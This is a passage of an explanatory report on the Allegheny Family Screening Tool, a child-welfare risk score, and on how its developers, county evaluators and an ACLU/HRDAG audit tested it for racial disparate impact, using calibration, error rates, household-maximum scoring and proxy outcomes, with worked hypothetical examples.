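# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluations as a template for disparate impact testing of government AI

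## The screening tool and what a disparate impact check measures

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. It gives each report a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). Staff began using it in August 2016 and still use it, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The tool's developers, evaluators under contract to the county, university researchers and a civil liberties group have all examined whether it treats Black and white families differently, and few government scoring systems have had so much scrutiny. Whether other agencies can apply the same tests to their own AI systems depends largely on who sees the score and what they may do with it.

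The county has 1.2 million residents and includes the city of Pittsburgh. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that Black residents make up 13.5% of the population, yet about half of all maltreatment reports involve at least one Black child. The county hired Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to build the tool, which is a possible conflict of interest. Scholars disagree about how much of such imbalances comes from biased reporting and how much from poverty and the risks that go with it. Either way, the imbalance exists before any model runs, and a screening tool can only affect what happens to families after they are reported.

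### From phone call to foster care

In a hypothetical case, a school nurse phones about a seven-year-old girl whose parents keep missing her medical appointments. Her three-year-old brother lives in the same home. The call becomes a referral, the county's term for a report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect.

State staff classify the nurse's allegation before the county acts. An allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse, becomes a "child protective services" (CPS) referral, which the county must investigate. The nurse alleges neglect, so hers is a "general protective services" (GPS) referral, which county staff may investigate or dismiss. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) report in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, which the county commissioned, that about 82% of referrals were GPS in the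 period that began in late October 2019. The software calculates a score for both kinds of referral, but the score can influence only GPS decisions. Evaluators have therefore used CPS referrals as a comparison group, since they come from the same county and the same years but the tool could not have altered their screening.

A call screener now records the details, checks the names against the county's Data Warehouse, adds anyone else in the household and runs the AFST. The model uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records and, since late 2018, birth records. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Removal is an imperfect proxy for serious maltreatment. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of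 the second version, explains that each score covers 5% of the child records, so a score of 20 places a child in the top 5% for predicted risk.

If the girl scores 12 and her brother 16, the screener sees only the 16, because the tool displays the highest score in the household. The tool is built so that scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records, but Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that 24% of referrals fell under the rule for high scores. The use of the household maximum probably explains much of the difference, since a family with four children has four chances at a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children. Displaying the household maximum can therefore affect the racial gap, even though the rule doesn't refer to race.

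Some families get no score, so a test of the score leaves them out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that they made up about 10% of referrals in April 2017, and that they were mostly people about whom the county's data warehouse held nothing beyond age, sex and address.

The screener sees a score of 16 on a colored bar, with no instruction attached. Had the brother scored 18, the screener would have seen only the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software would have sent the referral to investigation unless a supervisor overrode it with a written reason. For low-scoring households with older children, a low-risk protocol closes the referral by default. Supervisors make the final decision in every case, and they do depart from the defaults. Under the first version of the tool, staff investigated 61% of the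 referrals it marked as "mandatory" investigations and 31% of those in its low range.

If staff screen the nurse's referral in, or send it for investigation, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor may then open a case, which can lead to services, monitoring or, at the extreme, a judge ordering a child into foster care. Under the first version of the tool, about 9% of screened-in GPS referrals led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

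Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, although in 2018 the county extended access to the field-screening unit of its intake office, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. Keeping the score from investigators makes the tool easier to test. If an investigator knew that a family had scored 19, the findings might reflect the score, and comparing the two would prove little. The separation is incomplete, though, because the score still helps determine which families are investigated.

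### Versions and dates

The county has changed both the model and the rules around it, sometimes separately. The dates here follow Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince.

| From | Model | Default rules for GPS referrals |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2016 | Version 1: logistic regressions predicting removal and re-referral; screeners see the higher score | "Mandatory" investigation for removal scores of 18 or more, with supervisor override; no low-risk rule |
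| November 29, 2018 | Version 2: a LASSO model predicting removal only | High-risk protocol: top score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or under. Low-risk protocol: top score of 10 or less and every child 12 or older |
| July 23, 2019 | LASSO model with new data elements and new weights | No change |
| October 26, 2019 | No change | Low-risk protocol widens: top score of 12 or less and every child 7 or older |

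Version 2 used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors which add little, and kept 126 of the 451 available. The developers also stopped predicting re-referral, in part because it tended to overrepresent Black children. A racial gap measured in 2017 therefore applies to a model that the county has since replaced. Findings about staff behavior also depend on the version. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that after October 2019 staff screened in about 82% of children's cases in the high-risk protocol group, compared with 61% under Version 1.

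Sources label these models differently, so a calendar date identifies a finding better than a version number does. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the July 2019 model V3, while *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US advocacy group, labels a version in use in 2021 "V2.1". Sources also give two dates for the launch of Version 2, one of which is December 2018, the date in Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the high-risk protocol as requiring a child younger than 16, while other accounts put the age limit at 16 or under.

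The score range for "high risk" varies. The high band on the screener's display covers scores from 15 to 20, but Rittenhouse and colleagues use "high risk" only for scores from 18 to 20.

### Impact and intent

A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than another, regardless of intent. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of their race. If a county told screeners to treat Black families more harshly, that would be disparate treatment. Proving it would take evidence about instructions or motives, whereas a disparate impact check starts with data on outcomes.

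The AFST does not use race as an input. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it left race out because including it did not make the score more accurate, and acknowledged that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with race. The omission is therefore some evidence of intent but very little evidence of impact. Screeners can also often learn a child's race from the caller's description or the linked records.

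A statistical disparity is only the opening evidence in a disparate impact dispute. The agency can answer that the practice serves a real need, and a critic can reply that another practice would serve it with less disparity. Whether a court or regulator would act on the finding is a separate legal question.

In child welfare, it is also hard to decide what counts as a burden. An investigation brings a government employee into the home with the power to start a process that can end in the child's removal. It may also protect the child. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above the threshold for default investigation with children just below it. Those above had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months, and their parents were more likely to go to jail. If staff investigate Black families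 more often, those families bear more intrusion and their children may get more protection. A test that counts only investigations cannot separate the two, so analysts also want to know which families are investigated needlessly and which are missed.

### The main measures, on 200 invented referrals

A hypothetical set of 200 GPS referrals, half involving Black children and half involving white children, makes the measures easier to see. Staff investigate every referral that scores above a cutoff and close the rest. In this example, we also know which children would come to serious harm without help, though nobody ever knows this in practice.

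| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, harm would follow | 24 | 16 |
| Screened in, no harm | 36 | 24 |
| Screened out, harm follows | 4 | 6 |
| Screened out, no harm | 36 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The simplest measure is the selection rate, which here is the share of referrals that staff screen in. That share is 60% for Black children and 40% for white children, a gap of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. Both are worth checking because rates of 6% and 3% would differ by only three points but have a ratio of 2.

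Needless investigations are more common in the Black group. Among children who would come to no harm, staff investigate 36 of 72 in the Black group, a false positive rate of 50%, compared with 24 of 78 in the white group, or 31%. Staff miss harm more often in the white group. Among children who would come to harm, they miss 6 of 22 in the white group, a false negative rate of 27%, compared with 4 of 28 in the Black group, or 14%.

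In the same table, 40% of referrals above the cutoff involve real danger in both groups (24 of 60 and 16 of 40), as do 10% of those below it. This property is called calibration, and it means a screener can read a given score as the same risk whichever group the family belongs to. Someone could defend this invented tool by citing its calibration or criticize it by citing its false positives, and either reading of the table would be correct.

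They can both be right because harm is more common in one group (28%) than in the other (22%). Write *p* for the share of a group that would come to harm, *v* for the share of screened-in referrals where harm would follow, and *m* for the false negative rate. Per referral, staff correctly screen in *p*(1 − *m*) cases. Each of those comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* mistaken ones, and dividing by the unharmed share of the group gives

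false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

If *v* is the same for both groups but *p* differs, no improvement to the tool short of perfect prediction can make both error rates match across groups. An agency that promises a "fair" score therefore has to say which measure it means.

Differences in *p* may also justify part of the 20-point gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues use the term "unwarranted disparity" for a gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. In the invented table, staff screen in 86% of endangered Black children and 73% of endangered white children, a gap of 13 points. Among children in no danger, the gap is 19 points. Most of the raw gap remains in both groups, so the higher rate of harm explains little of it.

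Real studies have no direct record of harm, so they substitute a recorded event, and they choose different ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and any child on it enters foster care within six months. They also calculate rates as shares of all referrals, whereas the rates in the invented example above are shares of the harmed or the unharmed. By their method, the false negative rates in that example would be 4% and 6%, not 14% and 27%. They classify a referral as Black if it includes at least one Black child, and leave out the roughly 6% of referrals that involve neither a Black nor a white child. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince count individual children instead, and merge referrals that fall within 14 days of each other.

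### Score, decision and change

Unlike the staff in the invented example, real staff do not always follow the score, so asking whether the AFST is biased involves several questions that need different evidence.

An agency can check whether the score itself is skewed by comparing past scores with later outcomes, and it can do this before launch if it has good records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that up to the end of 2017 the tool gave 47% of Black children a score in its high band of 15 to 20, compared with 39% of white children, a gap of eight percentage points and a ratio of 1.2. Without error rates and calibration, this gap cannot show whether the scores were wrong.

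Staff decisions can be skewed differently from the scores, because screeners also have the caller's account and supervisors can override the default. If supervisors mostly override high scores for white families, the decisions will be more skewed than the scores. Overrides could just as easily make the decisions less skewed. To measure this, an agency needs a log that pairs each score with what the staff member then did, and many agencies don't keep one.

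A county deciding whether to keep such a tool most needs to know whether it made decisions more or less skewed than before. Until August 2016, screeners had access to the same warehouse records but little guidance on how to weigh them, and relied on their own judgment. Testing the score alone can't answer the question, because a skewed score could still improve on more skewed human judgment, and an even-handed one could make decisions worse, depending on who overrides it and when. An answer requires records from before the launch and some way to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. CPS referrals help with later outcomes such as removal, but not with screening, because the county investigates all of them, as it did before the launch. For screening decisions, Rittenhouse and colleagues used scores that the July 2019 model assigned in retrospect to referrals going back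 to January 2013, which let them compare families at the same level of predicted risk from years when screeners saw no score.

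## Testing the score against past cases

The developers could test the score before any screener saw it, because county records already showed what had happened to tens of thousands of children after earlier calls. Almost any agency with old case files can run a similar test, but it has to use the outcomes recorded in those files as a proxy for the truth.

### How the developers built the model

For the first version, the developers used 76,964 records from referrals made between April 2010 and 2014. Each record covered one child on one referral, so a call about two siblings produced two records. According to Allegheny County's 2017 methodology report, the developers added more than 800 variables about everyone named on the call, including parents, other children and the alleged perpetrator. These covered public benefits and the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code, as well as the county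 records described earlier. Many variables covered only the previous 90, 180, 365 or 548 days, so that recent events could carry a different weight from old ones.

The developers then followed each child for two years and predicted two outcomes: removal if the county investigated, and re-referral, meaning a new report about the same child, if the county closed the call. Each record shows what happened after only one of those decisions, so they trained the removal model only on the 46,503 records in which staff had screened the referral in, about 60% of the total.

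Both models were logistic regressions, although the 2017 report describes a similar method called probit. This kind of regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The developers kept 71 variables in the removal model and 59 in the re-referral model, using statistical cutoffs that they admitted were rather arbitrary.

The developers also tried a version that used race. Black children made up 37% of all referrals, 51% of the "mandatory" investigation group without race as an input, and 56% with it. Both versions placed 49% of children linked to a maltreatment death or near-death in the mandatory group, so they recommended leaving race out.

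For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues rebuilt the model on referrals from the same years and predicted only removal. The re-referral score had overrepresented Black children and had often run high for families in custody disputes, which produce repeated calls about the same issue. The developers added the type of allegation, which Version 1 had ignored, as a predictor. They dropped public benefits data and most behavioral health fields because the county's current records no longer matched the training data. They chose LASSO over random forests and XGBoost, which combine hundreds of decision trees. Those methods ranked children about as well, but their faults would have been harder to trace.

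### Accuracy figures and a flaw in the first test

A model can fit its training records closely and still fail on new ones, so the developers held back about 30% of the records for testing. Their main measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random child who entered foster care above a random child who did not. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

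The first figures were too high. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) reported in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that the random split had left some children, and some siblings from the same referral, in both the training and test records. Siblings often share an outcome, so the training records in effect contained some of the test outcomes. The developers had also chosen their variables using all the records, including the test records.

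The leak seems to have inflated the most flexible model's score the most. In early 2017 the developers reported an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, but with a clean split a random forest reached 0.77. A copy of the deployed regression, rebuilt without the leak, reached 0.74. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later gave the accuracy of Version 1 as 70%, which matches the result that Chouldechova and colleagues reported for a different regression, one that used every variable. Applications for benefits or housing also group people by household, so other agencies could easily make the same mistake.

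| Model | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, removal, as first reported | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Version 1, re-referral, as first reported | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Copy of Version 1, removal, clean split | 0.74 | Chart only | Chart only |
| Version 2, removal | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An AUC of about 0.75 means the model ranks about one in four pairs of children in the wrong order. In every row with figures by race, it ranks Black children less accurately than others, though under Version 2 the margins of error for the two groups overlap slightly.

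The model did beat simple rules of thumb. A rule that flagged every referral in which someone had at least two other referrals in the past year would have picked out 21% of referrals, and 15% of those led to a removal within two years. Of the 21% of referrals with the highest scores, 27% led to a removal within two years, although that estimate predates the discovery of the flaw.

According to the table that Vaithianathan and colleagues published, 48% of the test referrals that Version 2's high-risk protocol would have flagged had a child enter foster care within two years, though their text gives 43%. By either figure, more than half of the flagged referrals did not end in a removal. The protocol would have flagged 54% of all the test referrals that did, missing nearly half of them.

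### The 2018 fairness audit

AUC measures ranking, so two groups can have the same AUC even if a score of 18 means something different in each. Chouldechova, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested for this difference with four coauthors. Two of them, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped build the tool, so the audit was not independent.

The team tested the copy of Version 1 and a random forest that the developers were then considering as a replacement, using 14,417 screened-in records that had not been used in training. At each score, they compared the percentages of Black and white children who entered foster care within two years. In a calibrated tool, the two percentages would match at every score.

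Black and white children with the same high score entered foster care at different rates. Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children entered foster care, compared with 30% of white children. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. The copy of Version 1 was also poorly calibrated at scores of 1 to 5. The random forest was better calibrated at low scores but still had a gap at high scores.

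If removal is a fair sign of danger, the score overstated the danger to high-scoring white children compared with Black children, and the default rule applied to white families at a lower level of risk. Many critics of such tools would expect the reverse.

The results on error rates were less clear. To calculate them, the team flagged scores of 16 and above, which covered the riskiest 25% of records. The copy of Version 1 flagged 54% of the children who later entered foster care and 20% of those who did not. The audit shows error rates by race only in a chart, and they differ considerably at this cutoff. False positives were significantly more common for mixed-race children. Chouldechova and colleagues cautioned that an investigation can be justified even if no removal follows, so a false positive here is not always a mistake. They ran similar checks by sex and poverty status and found no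 strong sign of bias.

### Why the measures conflict

Some difference in error rates would remain even in a well-calibrated tool, and the false positive formula from the previous section shows how large it can be. Suppose an agency uses a tool on two groups of 1,000 children, with base rates (the share who enter foster care) of 15% and 10%. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the children who enter foster care, and 40% of the children it flags enter foster care (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The formula gives a false positive rate of (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.6, or about 16%, in the first group and (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.6 / 0.4) × 0.6, or 10%, in the second.

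| | Base rate 15% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Enter foster care | 150 | 100 |
| Flagged, enter foster care | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged, do not enter | 135 | 90 |
| Do not enter foster care | 850 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 10% |

Flagged children are later removed from their homes at the same rate in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of the children who are later removed. But among children who will never enter foster care, those in the group with the higher base rate of removal are more likely to be flagged.

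To lower that group's false positive rate to 10%, the agency would have to cut the group's false flags from 135 to 85. If the tool still caught 90 of the 150 removals, 51% of flags in that group would be followed by removal, compared with 40% in the other group. If the share stayed at 40% in both groups, the tool could catch only about 57 of the 150.

Equal PPV differs slightly from calibration, since one group's flagged children may mostly score 20 and another's 16. Chouldechova and colleagues cite several proofs that calibration leads to the same kind of conflict whenever base rates differ.

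None of this excuses the gap at a score of 20, because a calibrated tool would not have one. To close it, the team considered adjusting the scores separately within each racial group. That would lower the scores of the highest-scoring white children relative to those of Black children, so Black children would probably make up more of the flagged group, which could worsen the disparate impact. The software would also have to use each child's race, which could invite a claim of disparate treatment.

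Statistics can't determine which fairness measure to use. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked 12 parents and social workers to choose. The participants slightly preferred a model with equal error rates across groups to one that ignores traits such as race or one that flags every group at the same rate. The interviewers did not offer calibration as an option, and 12 people are too few to represent a county.

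The calibration problem persisted in Version 2. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that non-Black children got scores that were somewhat too high compared with those of Black children, whichever modeling method they used. They put more weight on relative risk. A flagged Black child was 3.1 times as likely to enter foster care as an unflagged Black child, and for other children the ratio was 3.2.

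Matching ratios are a weaker standard than calibration. If 60% of flagged children and 20% of unflagged children were removed in one group, and 30% and 10% in another, both ratios would be 3, but flagged children in the first group would be removed at twice the rate of those in the second. The ratios suggest that the tool separated higher-risk from lower-risk children about equally well within each group, but they are not evidence that a score means the same risk in every group.

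Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that "fairness is a process property, not just a model property", since staff could depart from the score and often did. They did not declare the tool fair or unfair.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The audit also proposed a thought experiment called the oracle test, which replaces the tool with an oracle that knows for certain which children will enter foster care. A more accurate model would not fix any worry that remains with the oracle. Bias in removal decisions is one such worry, because a perfect forecast of a biased decision would reproduce the bias.

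The developers knew removal was a compromise. To predict harm directly, they would have needed records of children whom the county had left alone after a report, and no such records exist. Deaths and near-deaths are less open to interpretation but too rare to use. Over nearly five years of referrals, only 21 children suffered a fatal or critical maltreatment injury more than 50 days after a call. Confirmed findings of maltreatment were also unsuitable because they have no meaningful definition for GPS referrals.

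The Allegheny County Department of Human Services disputes the charge that the tool merely predicts the agency's own behavior. It considers removal "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system because a judge decides each one and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. Chouldechova and colleagues add that call screeners don't make removal decisions, so they can't by themselves cause the removal that a high score predicts.

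That second point answers a narrow worry well, but the department's claim about judges is weaker. A judge hears only the cases that the agency brings, largely on evidence that its investigators collected. If investigators scrutinize Black families more closely or seek removal sooner, their choices have already shaped which families the judge sees.

This possibility also means that the audit's removal records alone can't show whether the score measured danger equally well in both racial groups. Suppose half of all children who score 20 are in serious danger, in both groups, and courts remove every endangered Black child but only three in five endangered white children. The removal rates would be 50% and 30%, as in the audit, even though the score measured danger equally well. Those rates would also result if 50% of the Black children and 30% of the white children were in serious danger and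 courts removed exactly those children.

#### Families the county never investigated

Selective labels are a further problem because the county learns what an investigation would have led to only for the families it investigates. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52% of GPS referrals. Within two years, 13% of screened-in children had entered foster care, compared with 5% of screened-out children. The screened-out children who entered care would generally have come back to the county's attention through a later report. The lower rate among screened-out children may mean that screeners chose well, or that the county missed harm in families it did not investigate.

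Screeners also had information that the model did not. If they investigated a family with a thin record because the caller described something alarming, and the child was later removed, the training data would show only a thin record followed by a removal. The model might then overestimate the risk for other families with thin records and mild allegations. Version 2 includes the type of allegation, which should help, though a category is much less detailed than a caller's account.

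It is hard to predict how this biases the scores by race. If staff investigated Black families on weaker grounds than white families, the white families in the training data would be higher-risk than white families in general, and the tool could overstate the risk for white families as a whole.

Researchers who study bail decisions can sometimes get around selective labels because courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Chouldechova and colleagues could not use that method because Allegheny's screeners and supervisors work in the same place and influence one another's decisions. In preliminary tests, the model still performed well on families whom staff had screened out and then investigated when another report came in soon afterward. But these families may have little in common with families whom nobody reported again.

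#### Feedback from the tool's own use

The tool can also affect the data that developers use to train its successors. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and most removals follow an investigation. The training records would therefore show many removals among families to which the old model gave high scores and few among those to which it gave low scores, even if the old model had been wrong about them.

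Version 2 did not have this problem because its training data came from referrals up to July 2014, and the developers followed outcomes only until July 31, 2016, the day before staff began using the tool. Agencies that retrain a model on records from after its launch can't avoid the problem this way.

The inputs also create a slower kind of feedback. Version 2 counts earlier referrals and recent case openings, so a family's next score may change if a high score leads the county to investigate and open a case. An agency could measure the effect of selective labels and feedback by investigating a small random sample of low-scoring referrals, but it would then be intruding on families it had little reason to suspect.

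### Hospital injuries as an outside check

The developers' best reply to the objections about removal uses records that the child welfare agency did not create. For the 2017 methodology report, a third party matched children's names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to records at UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county. Of 64,371 children named in reports, about a quarter had visited the hospital's emergency department or stayed as inpatients between 2002 and 2015.

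Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had visited the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The rates for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%. This is roughly what we would expect if the score tracks danger at home and not just clumsiness or frequent hospital use.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller analysis, comparing children in the top 5% of predicted risk with children in the bottom half.

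| Reason for hospital visit | Top 5% of risk, per 100 children | Bottom half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Abuse injury | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

One copy of the abstract gives these rates per 1,000 children, but per 100 fits the percentages in the 2017 report. As a placebo test, the team also checked whether the score was linked to hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and found no link. This suggests that the injury results do not simply reflect sicker children or families who use the hospital more.

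In the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling* (2020), a news item from the research center behind the tool, Vaithianathan described the work as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy for harm. The JAMA Pediatrics study does rebut the strongest form of the criticism, that the score predicts only what the agency will do, because it shows that children with high scores get hurt more often.

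The developers' 2019 report on Version 2 used the same hospital linkage and reported odds ratios by race for hospital visits after a referral. An odds ratio of 1 means children in the high-risk group were no more likely than others to have such a visit. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) |
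| Abuse injury | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

The high-risk label is less predictive of future injuries for Black children than for others. Vaithianathan interpreted this as a sign that the tool is especially sensitive to the risks facing white children, whom the county may be failing to protect. But the same figures could also arise if high scores for Black children reflect more past scrutiny and less danger.

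Injury rates at each score, broken down by race, would be the direct equivalent of the 2018 calibration test. They would show whether the gap in removals at the top of the scale has a matching gap in injuries. Odds ratios can't show this because they compare labeled and unlabeled children within each group, not whether a Black child with a score of 20 is more or less likely to be injured than a white child with the same score.

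The placebo test also looks weaker when the results are split by race. Among non-Black children, the high-risk group had higher odds of a cancer visit, with an odds ratio about as large as the one for abuse injuries. Cancer is rare and the interval is wide, so this could be chance. It could also mean that differences in who uses the hospital explain some of the link between scores and injuries among non-Black children. By contrast, Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that a similar project in San Diego County found no relationship between predicted risk and medical visits unrelated to maltreatment.

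Hospital records also contain human judgments. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, a 2024 study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford University found that clinicians were more likely to flag Black children's injuries as possible abuse. "Any injury" depends less on a clinician's suspicions, so it is the safer measure for comparing racial groups.

Injuries also don't correspond well to the decisions the tool informs. GPS referrals mostly concern neglect, and a child who is hungry or often left alone may never go to an emergency department with an injury. Still, hospital records can reveal harm that nobody reports to the county. Partly for that reason, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on how child protection workers use an algorithm, built its index of suspected maltreatment from hospital records.

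An agency copying this check would need an outside institution that sees most of the same people to share its records. Even Allegheny County got the hospital's records only through what the center called a "one-off linkage", so it can't repeat the check on later models unless the hospital shares its data again.

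## The civil liberties audit of the tool's design choices

People who helped build the tool took part in most of the tests described so far. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) came from a team at the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) that had no part in building it. Truth commissions and international tribunals have used HRDAG's statistical work. The county gave the team records and model weights at the ACLU's request.

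The team argued that choices developers treat as technical are policy choices, and examined what would have happened if the developers had chosen differently. One such choice was the "rather arbitrary" cutoff for keeping variables. The team mostly used the developers' own measures, such as AUC, even where it disagreed with the values behind them. It did not try to settle whether the tool is fair.

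The county supplied de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. These were nearly the same records the developers had used for Version 2, plus a few thousand more. The team also received the weights for Versions 1 and 2 and for the model in use in July 2021, along with three months of data from the tool's live use in early 2021. They did most of their analysis with the July 2021 weights, which they called V2.1. By the time they published, the county had switched to a model they called V3. This was apparently a later model than the July 2019 one that Rittenhouse and colleagues also call V3.

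### One score for the whole household

To illustrate the effect of showing only a household's highest score, the auditors imagined a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has two siblings, a 10-year-old who scores 10 and a 15-year-old who scores 18. The software could show all three scores, only the five-year-old's, or only the highest. Under the county's rules, the 15-year-old's score triggers the high-risk protocol.

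The county has a reasonable case for looking beyond the child named in the call. Its staff must assess every child on a referral, and that policy is older than the tool. The county's documentation for Version 1 also describes the labeling of alleged victims as "somewhat arbitrary". If the 15-year-old is in danger, a screener who sees only a score of 5 won't know it.

But the rule gives larger families more chances at a high score. Of all child records, 15% scored 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of *n* children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 28% for two children and 48% for four. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real effect is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to get a high score.

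When the team scored children individually, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates but differed at scores of 1 and 20. Under the household rule, the tool would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households high risk, a gap of 13 percentage points and a ratio of 1.65. The disparity looks smaller as a ratio of households that avoid the label, which is 67% to 80%, or 0.84. An agency that reports a ratio should say which outcome it is counting.

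The team counted a household as Black if county records listed at least one person on the referral as Black. Referrals that name more people are more likely to meet that definition, so household size could produce some of the gap. The team found that size did not account for it, because Black households had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary critical of the ACLU and of press coverage of the tool, argues that maltreatment is considerably more common among Black children because of social and economic disadvantage rooted in slavery and racism, so an accurate tool may well produce a gap. That could justify some difference in scores, but it doesn't fully answer the point about households, because the disparity grew when the auditors changed only how the model reported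 its results. Some of that growth may still reflect real risk, since a family with four children is more likely to have one who comes to harm.

In a research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) raised the possibility of showing screeners several scores for different outcomes. Showing a separate score for each child would be a further change.

### Measuring the tool the way staff use it

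The developers mostly tested whether each child's score predicted that child's removal, but staff make one decision per referral. Measured accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per child or per referral, even when the predictions and outcomes are the same.

Suppose there are 200 families with three children each. In 100 of them, the children score 5, 10 and 18, as in the auditors' example. In 30 of those families, a court later removes only the 15-year-old. In the other 100 families, no child scores above 17, and a court removes one child from each of five families. A false positive here is a flagged child or household with no removal.

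| Score used | Removal that counts | False positives | All cases without removal | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's own | That child's | 70 | 565 | 12% |
| Highest in household | Any child's | 70 | 165 | 42% |
| Highest in household | That child's | 270 | 565 | 48% |

In the first row, the model gets credit for every younger sibling it correctly scored as low risk, even though staff never see those scores. The second row counts each family once, which is closest to the decision that staff make. In the third, two siblings in every flagged family are assigned another child's high score.

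The audit team compared six such combinations of scores and outcomes. The tool often looked best when they measured it child by child, as the county had. With the household maximum or the protocol label, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences. They referred readers to an extended analysis, which was then forthcoming, for the detailed results. HRDAG's web page *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists the conference paper, the ACLU's version and a magazine article, but no extended analysis.

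The developers considered households in part of their analysis. Vaithianathan and colleagues used the referral as the unit when they calculated how many flagged referrals led to a removal and how many removals the flag would catch, but they used individual children for their comparisons by race.

The auditors also used cross-AUC. Ordinary AUC by race compares only children of the same race, but a screener handles one stream of calls, so it also matters how the model ranks children in different groups. Cross-AUC is the chance that a removed child from one group has a higher score than a child from the other group who stayed home. The auditors reported significantly worse results for Black people under all six combinations.

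This and the 2018 finding that the score overstated the risk of high-scoring white children can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If removal is more common in one group, even a well-calibrated model will tend to give higher scores to the children in that group who stay home. Those higher scores count as an error under cross-AUC but not in a calibration test.

A false positive can subject a family to an unneeded investigation. *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023), the magazine article by the same team, notes that agencies investigate more than three million US children a year and close most of those investigations without a finding of maltreatment.

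### Retraining the model without some of its data

In law, a less discriminatory alternative is a practice that would meet the agency's needs with less disparity. A critic can build and test such an alternative to a statistical model, but alternatives to a person's judgment are hard to test.

The auditor takes the same training records, deletes one group of variables, such as everything from juvenile probation, and reruns the developers' procedure on what remains. The auditor then scores the held-out records with the new model and compares it with the original on accuracy and on whom each model flags. If accuracy barely changes and the racial gap in flags shrinks, the agency needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the deleted data.

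The result depends on how the procedure chooses variables. LASSO looks for the weights β that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … ).

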